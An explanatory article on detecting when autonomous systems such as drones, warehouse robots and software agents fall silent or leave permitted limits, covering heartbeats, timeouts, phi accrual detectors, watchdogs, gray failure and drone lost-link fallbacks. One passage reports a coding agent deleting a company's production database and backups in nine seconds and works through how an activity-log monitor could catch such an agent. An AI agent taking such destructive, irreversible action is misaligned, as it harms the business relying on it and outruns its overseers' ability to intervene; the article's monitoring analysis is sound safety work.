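# Detecting when an autonomous system has stopped responding or left its permitted limits

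## What has to be detected, and how quickly

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents, which are programs driven by a language model that carry out tasks on a computer through tools such as a command line or a database connection. A fault in an autonomous system can last until someone happens to look, because nobody is controlling each movement and so placed to notice it, as a person flying an aircraft by hand usually would. Failure detection covers the sensors, messages, timers and rules that let a person or another machine recognise the fault in time to act.

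Most of the detection methods come from railways, aviation, car electronics and computer networks, and they now have to work on a large scale. Amazon says its delivery drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*.

### Four conditions

Silence means that an observer expects a message, an answer or a movement from the system and receives nothing. Activity without progress means that the system runs and answers normally but gets no closer to finishing its task, such as a robot that keeps circling the same aisle. Unexpected behaviour means that the system does something its designers and operators did not foresee, whether or not it breaks a rule. Departure from permitted limits means that the system leaves its operating envelope, which is the states, places and actions it is allowed. A drone's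 envelope usually includes a geofence, a boundary that its software stores as map coordinates and heights.

These conditions need separate names because detecting them takes different evidence. A heartbeat is a message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A missing heartbeat reveals silence, but heartbeats don't show whether the system is making progress. To detect a lack of progress, an observer has to know what the task is and how long it should take. To detect a departure, the observer needs a written limit and a trustworthy measurement to compare with it. No written limit defines unexpected behaviour, so the observer needs some picture of normal operation to detect it.

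A failure can begin as unexpected behaviour and lead to a departure from permitted limits. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes such a case at Goodwood Aerodrome in July 2019. Just over a minute into a demonstration flight, a 95 kg uncrewed aircraft levelled off without a command from the pilot. It then climbed to about 8,000 feet, into controlled airspace where flights to Gatwick hold before landing, and came down 700 metres outside its designated area.

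### What the drone, its operator and air traffic control can observe

Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, takes off, flies and lands autonomously while a pilot monitors it (Javed, *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). The table lists the information each observer would typically have about one such drone on its way to a customer's garden.

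| Condition | The drone's own sensors and software | The operator's screen | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No signal from the ground, though flight may be normal; nothing at all if the computer has stopped | Position and battery readings stop updating | Usually nothing, unless the operator calls |
| Activity without progress | Motors and sensors normal; battery draining; package still on board | Live, normal readings and an arrival time that keeps slipping | A drone inside its permitted airspace |
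| Unexpected behaviour | Possibly nothing, if the software is acting on a wrong reading | A manoeuvre that is absent from the flight plan | Nothing, unless the path changes enough to affect other traffic |
| Departure from limits | A position outside the geofence, if the position estimate is right | A track that crosses the line on the map, if the drone reports its true position | An aircraft where it has no clearance, or a telephone call |

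The drone gets the evidence first, but its fault detection often relies on the same sensors as its controls. In December 2024 two MK30s on a test range cut power to their propellers, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. Faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses, had led the software to register a landing, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The drones' own measurements showed nothing wrong. A drone in a display swarm of 540 failed in a similar way. Vibration corrupted its height estimate, the software reacted to a descent that was not happening, and the drone climbed out of its geofence. The AAIB reported that its motors then cut automatically and it landed 50 metres beyond the safety area around the show.

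Operators depend heavily on the data the aircraft sends them. During a test flight over Salisbury Plain in December 2025, a faulty navigation module caused a drone to fly through its geofence. The operator ended the flight after confirming that the drone was not over a populated area. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) records that the company added a clear pilot alert for faulty position data only after this flight. The Goodwood pilot was better placed because he was watching the aircraft itself and knew what he had commanded.

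Air traffic services learned of the Goodwood aircraft by word of mouth. The pilot told the aerodrome's operations manager, who told the information officer in the tower, who told the national air traffic provider. Regulators want a more direct route. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) lets member states designate airspace for managed drone traffic and add a conformance monitoring service there. Operators can use that service to check whether they are complying with their flight authorisation, according to the summary in *Regulation 2021/664 U-space Regulatory Framework*. Under the American proposal for flights beyond the pilot's sight, certified data companies would check that drones keep to their flight plans. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that operators could do the checking themselves if they met the same requirements,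 but they would then have no outside observer. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Sometimes the best-placed observer has no role in the system. In November 2026 a customer in Michigan watched an MK30 delivery drone leave his garden and realised that it was about to rise into a fibre-optic cable, but he had no way to report it. The drone hit the cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage.

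### Why silence is ambiguous

When a drone's messages stop, the drone may have crashed, its radio may have failed while it flies on, or its computer may be overloaded and sending messages late. In each case, the operator's screen shows a last known position that no longer changes.

When computers exchange messages with no upper limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a machine runs, and have no synchronised clocks, no machine can tell whether another has stopped or is merely slow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), by Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson, proves that under these conditions the machines cannot guarantee agreement on even a single yes-or-no value if one of them may crash. A machine that is missing a vote may wait for ever, but if it goes ahead, it may find that the vote was only late. Chandra and Toueg later traced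 the impossibility to the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from a very slow one.

To detect that a system has stopped responding, engineers choose a timeout, a length of silence after which an observer treats the system as failed or out of contact. This assumes that a working system would have been heard from by then. Chandra and Toueg point out that workloads vary unexpectedly, so such assumptions hold at best with some probability. Any timeout will therefore sometimes lead the observer to treat a working system as failed.

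A drone that has stopped communicating may still be flying. The AAIB's *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022) describes a police drone that drifted out of sight in 2020 and lost communication, but was still flying in its automatic landing mode when it hit a house. Regaining contact may also prove little. CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, described a flight on which two radio errors cleared by themselves and the drone then breached its geofence.

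At Goodwood, the crew could not tell during the flight whether the aircraft's "kill switch" was still connected. A crew member could send it a command to stop the motors, but the switch sent nothing back. The AAIB noted that if the connection failed in flight, nobody would know until they tried to use the switch. It had passed its test before take-off but did not work when the crew needed it.

### False alarms, missed detections and delay

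A detector can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or raise none when the system has failed or left its permitted limits (a missed detection). It can also raise a correct alarm late. The detection delay is the time from the start of the failure or departure until someone or something recognises it.

The alarm threshold affects how often false alarms occur, how quickly a fault is detected and which faults are missed. Suppose a control room raises an alarm whenever a drone's position reports stop for a set number of seconds. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a healthy radio link produces a gap longer than 3 seconds on one flight in 100, and longer than 10 seconds on one flight in 10,000. At 6,000 flights a day, a 3-second threshold gives about 60 false alarms daily, while a 10-second threshold gives about four a week. However, the longer threshold delays detection.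 At its reported speed of 67 miles an hour, an MK30 covers about 30 metres a second, so it travels 300 metres before the alarm instead of 90. The longer threshold also misses a real fault that interrupts the reports for eight seconds and then clears.

In general, if an alarm sounds whenever some measured quantity *X* exceeds a threshold *θ*, the two error rates are:

- false alarm rate = P(*X* > *θ*, given a healthy system)
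- missed detection rate = P(*X* ≤ *θ*, given a failed system)

If an alarm sounds when a measurement *X* exceeds a threshold *θ*, lowering *θ* can only raise the rate of false alarms and reduce the rate of missed failures. As long as healthy and failed systems produce overlapping values of *X*, no threshold eliminates both errors. The right setting depends on the harm each error causes, including people's tendency to stop trusting an alarm that is usually false.

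Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal switches underneath that were pushed in by the ground on landing. Its software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed, according to a person cited in a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal republished. If each sensor is wrong one time in 100, independently of the others, a two-out-of-three vote is wrong with probability 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about three times in 10,000. Independence matters because rain that confuses one lidar might well confuse a second, but it does not press a metal switch. The MK30 has no such switches, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the 2024 crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors.

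### The time budget

How fast a detector must be depends on how soon the failure can hurt someone or destroy something. Every design has to satisfy one inequality:

**detection delay + decision time + time to act < time to harm**

For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 defines a "fault tolerant time interval", the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within this interval. Because it is a minimum, designers must plan for the fastest route to harm. Texas Instruments, in a manual for one of its microcontrollers, likens the interval to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, a broader standard for safety-related electronics. The interval is often less certain than the time needed to detect and react. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that engineers can record exactly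 when a fault occurs, but currently rely on subjective judgement to say when the hazardous event begins.

A railway vigilance device, or alerter, sounds an alarm if the train driver has not touched the controls for a set time, and applies the brakes if there is still no response. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets that time, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, with a tolerance of 10 seconds. This gives 40 seconds at 60 miles per hour and 80 seconds at 30, so the train travels two-thirds of a mile in either case.

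Suppose a delivery drone's planned route passes 300 metres from a hospital helipad, and a navigation fault turns the drone straight towards it. At 30 metres a second, the time to harm is 10 seconds. The monitor waits for three consecutive off-route reports, one a second, before it raises an alarm. A pilot watching several drones needs 8 seconds to find the right one and choose a response, and the drone needs 4 seconds to brake. The total is 15 seconds, and the drone reaches the helipad before it starts to slow down. If software orders the stop within half a second, in place of the pilot, the total falls to 7.5 seconds. Alternatively, the pilot can keep the decision if the route is moved more than 450 metres from the helipad.

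Accidents have exceeded this time budget at different stages. Two-thirds of a mile of track allows much more time than there was in the 2024 MK30 crashes. An object dropped from 217 feet reaches the ground in about 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance, which is too little time for a remote pilot to recognise the fault and intervene. AAIB's *Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024) reports twelve seconds between a drone's geofence breach and its impact with the ground. The pilot first applied full throttle, which made the aircraft overcorrect, and finally closed the throttle to bring it down. At Goodwood the crew recognised the problem and decided what to do almost at once, but they had no working means of intervening during the four and a half minutes or so that the aircraft stayed up.

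An autonomous system can do harm within seconds even if it controls no moving parts. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, along with backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to both Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The Computing article quotes the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that the agent did this in a single request to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours.

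In a plausible monitoring arrangement, a program scans the agent's activity log once a minute, so detection can take 60 seconds. An engineer then needs two minutes to read the alert and decide, and another 10 seconds to revoke the agent's access. The total is 190 seconds, about 21 times the nine seconds available. A program that checks every second and revokes access automatically might finish in three seconds, which satisfies the inequality. It may still save nothing, because if one request triggers the whole deletion, revoking access afterwards does not cancel that request.

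For an action of this kind, either the check has to happen before the request is sent, or the time to harm has to be longer. A cloud provider can lengthen it by keeping deleted data restorable for a day. The time available then rises from nine seconds to 86,400, which is long enough even for the once-a-minute scan with an engineer reading the alerts.

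## Heartbeats, timeouts and watchdog timers

When a system sends regular heartbeats, an observer can treat a missing one as a sign that the system has stopped responding. Most of the detection delay comes from the interval between heartbeats and the time the observer waits for one to arrive. The longer this delay, the less of the time budget remains for deciding and acting.

### From a missed heartbeat to an alarm

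Consider a warehouse robot that reports to a control computer over a wireless network. A failure detector is the component that judges, from messages or their absence, whether the robot has failed. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The robot sends a short numbered message every second.
2. When a message arrives, the detector starts a timer set to the timeout, for example three seconds.
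3. If a newer message arrives before the timer runs out, the detector restarts the timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the detector marks the robot as suspect and the control computer carries out a fallback, such as keeping other robots out of the same aisle.
5. If a message arrives after that, the detector clears the mark.

In some systems, the observer sends requests and the monitored system replies. The *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* page in the documentation for Apache Pekko, an open-source toolkit for programs that run across many computers, describes requests sent every second by default, with the replies serving as heartbeats. An uncrewed aircraft can use the same procedure to monitor its ground station, timing how long the station has been silent.

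Detection takes longest when the robot fails immediately after sending a heartbeat. If the next heartbeat is due one second later and the detector waits two more seconds, the alarm comes three seconds after the failure. This is why the rule of thumb for the worst-case detection delay is the sending interval plus the timeout. The rule applies when the timeout runs from the time the next heartbeat was due. In the five steps above, the timeout runs from the last arrival, so it already includes the interval, and the worst case is the timeout plus the last heartbeat's transit time.

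*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) identifies two weaknesses in timers that start when a heartbeat arrives. First, the worst-case detection time includes the longest possible delay of the last heartbeat, which in many systems is orders of magnitude above the average. Second, a heartbeat that arrives unusually quickly starts the timer early, which makes the next heartbeat more likely to seem late.

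Their alternative sets the checking times in advance. The detector makes its *i*-th check a fixed period *δ* after the robot is scheduled to send heartbeat *i*. If neither that heartbeat nor any later one has arrived, the detector marks the robot as suspect until one does. If the robot sends heartbeats at intervals of *η*, the detection delay never exceeds *δ* + *η*, however the network behaves. This version needs synchronised clocks, but a variant estimates the expected arrival times instead. Chen and colleagues show that no other detector with the same sending rate and the same limit on detection delay is more likely to correctly report a working system as working at a random moment.

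### How often lost heartbeats cause false alarms

Wireless networks lose messages, so a detector that reacted to every missing heartbeat would raise alarms constantly. Designers therefore usually wait for several misses in a row. Suppose the network loses each heartbeat with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the detector raises an alarm after *k* consecutive misses. A false alarm begins when one heartbeat gets through and the next *k* do not:

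**false alarms per sending interval = (1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ**

When message delays are negligible, the formula that Chen and colleagues derive gives a simple estimate of the false alarm rate. With one heartbeat a second, 5% loss and an alarm after three consecutive misses, the rate is 0.95 × 0.05³, or about 0.00012 a second. That is about 0.43 false alarms an hour.

| Misses before the alarm | Longest detection delay | False alarms, one robot | False alarms, 1,000 robots |
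|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 3 seconds | 0.43 an hour | about 430 an hour |
| 4 | about 4 seconds | one in 47 hours | about 21 an hour |
| 5 | about 5 seconds | one in 936 hours | about one an hour |

Waiting two more seconds cuts false alarms by a factor of 400 if heartbeat losses are independent. This assumption fails when a robot drives behind a steel rack, because it loses one heartbeat after another for as long as it stays there.

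If the average loss stays at 5% but a heartbeat that follows a lost one has a 50% chance of being lost too, three misses in a row happen about 22 times an hour instead of 0.43 times. Five in a row happen between five and six times an hour, whereas the independent model predicted one in 936 hours. An engineer who measured only the average loss would see no difference between the two networks.

Real links can lose many heartbeats in a row. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes a week-long test in which a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan. The network lost only 0.4% of the 5,845,712 heartbeats. If those losses had been independent, a run of three or more would have occurred about once in three weeks. Instead there were 48 runs of at least 34, the longest of which lasted 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes,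 although neither computer failed during the week.

Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, replace the single loss probability with a model in which the chance of losing a heartbeat depends on how many the network has just lost. In their simulations, this worked better than Chen and colleagues' method on networks with bursts and about as well on networks without them. To use such a model, an engineer has to record the lengths of the runs of lost heartbeats on the actual link. But no practical timeout for a moving robot would be longer than two minutes, so on a link with gaps that long, the fallback has to be something the operator can accept when the robot is healthy, such as slowing down.

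### Measuring a detector

The share of time for which a detector is right is a poor measure of how well it works, because brief false alarms barely reduce it even when they cause long stoppages. In the example with three misses and independent losses, the detector raises ten false alarms a day, each lasting about a second, until the next heartbeat gets through. It is therefore right about a working robot 99.99% of the time. But if every alarm stops an aisle for five minutes while someone checks, the false alarms cause 50 minutes of stoppages a day.

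For this reason Chen and colleagues specify a detector by three quantities:

- Detection time runs from the failure to the moment when the detector starts to suspect the system permanently.
- Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false alarm to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration is how long the detector takes to withdraw a false alarm.

The other common measures can be calculated from the two that concern mistakes. For example, the rate of false alarms is one divided by the average recurrence time, and the probability of a correct answer about a working system is one minus the ratio of the average mistake duration to the average recurrence time.

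A designer can also calculate the settings from the requirements. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and takes 0.02 seconds on average to deliver the rest. Their procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a check 20.03 seconds after each sending time. In effect, the detector reports a crash after three consecutive heartbeats fail to arrive in time. Sending heartbeats less often would reduce traffic but leave too few within the 30 seconds to keep mistakes that rare.

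The calculation assumes that losses are independent and that the network's behaviour stays the same. Chen and colleagues note that a corporate network may behave differently at night than during working hours, and suggest re-estimating the loss and delay from recent heartbeats.

### Why certainty needs an assumption about time

A more reliable network would not remove the problem. The 1985 impossibility proof by Fischer and colleagues already assumes a network that delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though with no limit on the delay.

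The proof concerns machines that have to agree on 0 or 1, and it has two steps. The first is to show that at least one starting position leaves both outcomes open. The possible starting positions can be arranged so that neighbours differ in only one machine's input. If every position had a fixed outcome, some position that leads to 0 would be next to one that leads to 1. But if the machine whose input differs stays silent, the others can't tell the two positions apart and so reach the same decision in both, which contradicts the assumption that the two outcomes are fixed and different.

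The second step shows that the machines can remain undecided. While both outcomes are possible, any waiting message can be delivered through some order of events that keeps both possible. Repeating this gives an endless run in which every message arrives but no machine decides. Any agreement method that never gives contradictory answers therefore has moments when one slow machine can hold up all the others indefinitely.

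Fischer and colleagues left open whether agreement is possible in practice. They called for models that make realistic assumptions about timing, as a timeout does, or for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg move the timing assumption into a separate component, a failure detector, that is allowed to be wrong. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every machine that has crashed, and accuracy limits its false suspicions of working machines. A useful detector needs both properties, because it could be complete by always suspecting every machine, or accurate by never suspecting any.

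Completeness is strong if every working machine eventually suspects each crashed one permanently, and weak if at least one working machine does. Phan-Ba (2015), in *A literature review of failure detection*, explains that weak completeness can be turned into strong completeness, because the machine that notices a crash can tell the rest. Accuracy is strong if no machine is suspected before it crashes, and weak if at least one working machine is never suspected. Either form of accuracy can hold from the start or only from some later time. The two forms of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes of detector.

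Even the weakest of the eight detectors lets machines reach agreement, provided that a majority keep working. It need only meet two conditions. Each crashed machine must eventually be suspected permanently by some working machine, and from some time on, one particular working machine must not be suspected by any working machine. The detector may wrongly suspect all the other working machines for ever. If it doesn't meet these conditions, the machines may never decide, but they will not decide on different values.

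To approximate such a detector, Chandra and Toueg describe a timeout that grows after each mistake. If a heartbeat arrives from a machine the detector already suspects, it removes the suspicion and waits longer next time. In many real systems, the detector then stops wrongly suspecting at least one machine for long enough to finish the task. This suits a database better than a robot, since every extension of the timeout leaves less time to act before harm occurs. Chen and colleagues also object to guarantees that only hold eventually, because a detector that takes an hour to notice a crash can satisfy them but is useless to a program that has to reach agreement many times a minute.

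A designer can also have the system force any machine it suspects of crashing to crash, so that the rest can safely carry on without it even if the suspicion was wrong. Chandra and Toueg mention Isis as a system that does this. In a warehouse, the designer can use a separate circuit to cut the silent robot's motor power before another robot enters the aisle. The second robot is then safe from the first even if the alarm was false.

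### The phi accrual detector

A fixed timeout does not adjust for how regular the heartbeats usually are. A 1.6-second silence that is normal on a link where the gaps between heartbeats vary a lot is unusual on one where they hardly vary. The detector of Hayashibara and colleagues outputs a number, phi, that grows as the silence lasts, instead of a yes-or-no result.

The detector keeps the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the experiments, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between them. It then assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability, under that curve, that a gap lasts no longer than *t*. The probability that a gap lasts longer is 1 − *F*(*t*). This quickly becomes tiny as *t* grows, so the detector takes its logarithm and reverses the sign:

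**phi = −log₁₀(1 − *F*(time since last heartbeat))**

Each additional unit of phi means a silence this long is ten times less likely. Suppose the mean gap is 1 second and the current silence has lasted 1.6 seconds. If the standard deviation is 0.2 seconds, the silence is three standard deviations above the mean, the probability of a longer gap is 0.00135, and phi is 2.87. If the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds, the probability of a longer gap is 0.115 and phi is 0.94.

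Different programs can react at different values of phi. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a master computer that distributes jobs to workers. At a low value of phi, the master stops sending new jobs to the silent worker. At a moderate value it gives the unfinished jobs to other workers, and at a high value it removes the worker from its list. Temporarily pausing new work does little harm, so the master can react early even if it is often wrong.

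Phi is calculated from the chance that a gap between heartbeats would last this long if the system were still sending them, so it is not the probability that the system has failed. To work out that probability, an observer also has to know how often the system fails. At phi = 3, one gap in a thousand from a healthy system would last this long. If the system crashes, on average, once in a million heartbeat intervals, about a thousand healthy gaps will reach this value for every crash, and the probability of a crash is around 0.1%. For a prototype that crashes once in a hundred intervals, the probability at the same phi is about 91%. In both cases, a broken link would raise phi just as a crash does.

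Software documentation sometimes blurs this distinction. Apache Pekko's documentation describes phi as representing "the likelihood that the node is down". Hazelcast is a system for storing data across a group of computers, and its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* documentation says that a threshold of 1 gives about a 10% possibility of an incorrectly identified failure. If the bell curve fits, about 10% of the gaps between heartbeats from a healthy node would cross that threshold, but the share of alarms that are false could be far higher.

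A normal distribution often fits the gaps between heartbeats badly. In the week-long trial the gaps averaged 103.9 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 104.1, mostly because of lost messages. A normal distribution with those values would make about 16% of the gaps shorter than zero. The poor fit matters most when heartbeats have been arriving regularly. If gaps average 1 second with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single lost heartbeat produces a two-second gap, ten standard deviations above the mean, and phi jumps to about 23. The default threshold is 8 in Pekko and 10 in Hazelcast, so one lost message would trigger an alarm.

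Both products add safeguards against this. Hazelcast sets a minimum standard deviation, 100 milliseconds in its example, and Pekko lets the operator allow for pauses of several seconds. Pekko's documentation says that adjusting this allowance is usually enough, without changing the threshold. An issue-tracker proposal, *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, notes that most advice to users comes down to adjusting this allowance, and recommends a plain timeout with a single setting. It adds that most people care how long a system takes to answer, and few care whether it is up with 99.66% probability. Hazelcast uses a fixed deadline by default, according to its *Failure Detector Configuration*.

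Measurements by Hayashibara and colleagues give the proposal some support. They replayed the recorded week through their own detector, phi, and the older one by Chen and colleagues. Phi did slightly better when set to react fast, but slightly worse when set to avoid mistakes. Its advantage is that many programs can share one detector and choose their own thresholds.

Adaptation can also make the detector too slow for a machine that can cause injury. As the link deteriorates, the gaps between heartbeats vary more, so phi rises more slowly and the detector takes longer to react, but the machine can cause harm just as quickly. Such a machine also needs a fixed limit on how long the silence can last, however irregular its recent heartbeats have been.

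### Watchdog timers

Unlike a heartbeat, a watchdog timer works without a link to an observer. It is a countdown, usually in a separate circuit on or beside the processor, that the software must keep restarting. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit resets or stops the system. A good watchdog runs from its own clock, so the countdown continues even if the processor's main clock fails.

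The simplest watchdog timer catches only software that signals too late. For example, a robot's control loop might take 20 milliseconds and then restart a 30-millisecond countdown. If a fault makes the program skip the sensor readings, the loop may finish in 2 milliseconds, and the watchdog never fires because the countdown keeps restarting early. A windowed watchdog also treats an early signal as a fault. If it accepted signals only between 15 and 30 milliseconds after the previous one, it would reset the robot on the first shortened loop.

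Neither type identifies which part of the software sent the signal. Most controllers run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Suppose one thread drives the motors, another detects obstacles and a third handles communication, and a programmer has the communication thread restart the watchdog because it runs so regularly. If the obstacle thread stops, waiting for data that never comes, the communication thread still restarts the watchdog on time and sends heartbeats to the control computer. Both safeguards therefore indicate that the robot is working normally, even though it can no longer detect obstacles.

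The usual remedy is to check that every thread has run. Each thread advances its own counter after finishing a round of work, and a supervising routine restarts the watchdog only if all the counters have moved since the last check. If the obstacle thread instead advances its counter before processing the camera image, the counter shows only that the thread started. Even a correctly placed counter doesn't show that the thread's result was correct.

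Mars Pathfinder, a NASA lander that reached Mars in July 1997, depended on a check of this sort. Its computer ran many tasks with different priorities. One high-priority task regularly checked whether another had finished distributing data from the spacecraft's instruments and other equipment to the rest of the software. A few days into the mission, the check began to fail occasionally, and each failure made the computer reset. The distribution task was waiting for a shared resource held by a low-priority weather task, and medium-priority tasks were keeping the weather task from running and releasing the resource.

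The processor was still running, and the task that made the check was working normally. If that task had only signalled that it was running itself, there would have been no reset. The check detected the fault because it tested whether another task had finished its work. The reset cleared the blockage but not its cause, so the fault came back, and each time the rest of that day's planned activities were delayed until the next day. Engineers reproduced the problem on a duplicate on Earth and sent the lander a change that temporarily raised the weather task's priority whenever a more important task was waiting for it.

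A reset also takes time, during which the system controls nothing. If a hovering drone's flight computer needs two seconds to restart and the motors stop meanwhile, the drone falls almost 20 metres. The restart counts as part of the time to act in the time budget. If the system cannot go uncontrolled for that long, it needs a second controller that can take over, or a fallback that works without a computer, such as a spring-loaded brake.

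### Gray failure

Many faults in large computer networks resemble that of the robot that keeps signalling while its obstacle detection is dead. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Microsoft engineers and researchers, describes a request-handling module that is stuck while the heartbeat module beside it works normally. The error-handling software detects no fault, and customers get no answer. From first-hand experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Huang, Guo and colleagues judge that faults of this type cause most cloud incidents.

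A system suffers a gray failure when at least one of its users, which can be a person or another program, observes that it is unhealthy while its own failure detector reports that it is healthy. The definition covers slow disks, networks that drop some packets and programs that run short of memory, because in each case the user and the detector disagree.

In one type of incident on Azure, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe problems reaching the network, but Azure's management software recorded them as healthy until a customer complained. The software judged their condition from heartbeats, which a program on the same physical computer collected through an internal connection and passed on. That connection still worked, but customers were using a different path, which the heartbeats did not test.

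Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. In one case, a reporting bug hid the fact that an Azure storage server was almost full, so the storage manager kept sending it data. The server crashed and restarted, which briefly made it look healthy but freed no space, and the manager sent it more data. After several rounds, a monitoring system detected the repeated restarts and took the server out of service. Its load moved to the remaining servers, more of them ran short of space, and the failure spread.

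Spare equipment can also increase exposure to partial failures. Traffic moves to other switches when a network switch crashes, but it usually continues to flow through a switch that only drops packets now and then. Huang and colleagues consider a request that a server splits into *m* parts, each of which passes through one of *n* switches at random. The probability that at least one part passes through a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ. With 16 switches and 50 parts, that is 96%. One faulty switch can therefore delay nearly every request, and each added switch is another that could develop the fault.

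Gray failures often develop in stages. A program with a memory leak, which fails to release memory it no longer needs, works normally at first. Then it slows down, and users notice while the heartbeats continue. Finally it crashes, and the detector reports it. The detection delay may be a few seconds from the crash but hours from the start of the trouble. A single heartbeat may also have to represent a lot of activity. *Gray Failure*, a conference talk by Huang and Li (2024), shows a process with 233 live threads, which an outside observer would treat as one component that is either up or down.

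Huang and colleagues recommend that operators measure several aspects of a system's health and test it the way its users use it. Azure could have detected the disconnected virtual machines earlier from performance counters inside them, because their network traffic fell sharply soon after the fault began. Test messages between servers can reveal delays that a simple connection check would miss. Operators can also combine reports from many machines to find a switch that drops packets only occasionally, which no single machine could identify.

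A cloud provider's tests cannot reproduce every customer's use of the system, and running them frequently adds load to equipment that may already be performing poorly. The equivalent test is easier for the warehouse robot. The control computer can require each heartbeat to include the time of the last camera image that the obstacle thread finished processing. If the thread stops, that time stops advancing, even though heartbeats keep arriving. The test would not detect a thread that processes every image but misses the obstacle, just as regular activity from a software agent would not reveal that it was repeating the same failed step.

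## Lost control links and silent aircraft

An aircraft that loses its control link has to keep flying or land somewhere, whereas a warehouse robot that stops receiving heartbeats can stand still until someone checks it. The aircraft's operator therefore has to decide before take-off where it will go if the pilot can no longer reach it. Air traffic controllers have to learn of that decision soon enough to keep other aircraft out of the way.

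### From the first missing message to the fallback

Lost link is the loss of the radio or network connection through which a pilot commands or monitors an uncrewed aircraft. The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink carries the aircraft's position and condition back to the pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. Its 2016 notice to controllers, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, treats the failure of either the uplink or the downlink as a lost link.

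The aircraft detects a lost uplink with a timer, as in the open-source drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. According to *GCS Failsafe*, ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones starts the fallback after five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground control station, unless the operator has changed that default. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 75 metres in that time.

The timeout matters most when a person is steering by hand. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the drone keeps following the last known stick position until the timeout expires. If the pilot was holding the stick fully forward, the drone continues forward.

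PX4 therefore splits the delay in two. When a short first timer runs out, the drone holds, with a multi-rotor hovering and a fixed-wing aircraft circling. A second timer then allows time for the link to recover or the pilot to take over. If neither happens, the drone carries out its main fallback, which can be to return to its launch point, land where it is, stop its motors or end the flight another way, such as by opening a parachute. On long flights, the operator can lengthen the second timer so that a brief dropout does not end the flight. The drone holds during the extra time, so it does not fly any further on an old command.

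ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft also responds to a lost link in two stages. According to *Plane Failsafe Function*, the aircraft goes back to its previous mode if the link recovers during the short stage. If the link stays down longer, the aircraft returns to the launch point by default.

The timer does not show why the messages stopped. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* lists several possible causes, including the pilot switching off the transmitter, the aircraft flying out of radio range, and a wire breaking between the receiver and the autopilot. Returning to the launch point is a sensible default for all three. It may bring an out-of-range aircraft back into contact, and in the other cases it at least makes the landing place predictable.

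Some settings determine whether a drone reacts at all when its ground station goes silent. ArduPilot's check for ground station heartbeats stays inactive until a ground station connects, because otherwise every drone flown with only a hand-held controller would trigger it. In *Copter GCS failsafe*, Mackay (2014) worried that if a pilot disconnected the ground station on purpose, the drone would treat this as a failure and unexpectedly return or land.

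PX4 has a setting for operators who fly several drones from one ground station and expect to lose manual control of some of them. When the setting is on, a drone that loses its controller during manual flight holds as if the pilot had commanded it, and the operator gets no failure alert. This avoids unnecessary alarms, but a real loss of control looks the same on the screen as a deliberate pause.

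### Why the aircraft and its pilot can disagree

The aircraft monitors the link through messages on the uplink, and the pilot monitors it through messages on the downlink. Either direction can fail while the other works, so the aircraft can register a lost link while the pilot still sees a working one, or the reverse.

| Uplink | Downlink | What the aircraft does | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|---|
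| Working | Lost | Carries on with its flight, because heartbeats still arrive | A frozen position, as after a crash |
| Lost | Working | Starts its fallback when the timer expires | Live data from an aircraft that does not respond to commands and then turns back |
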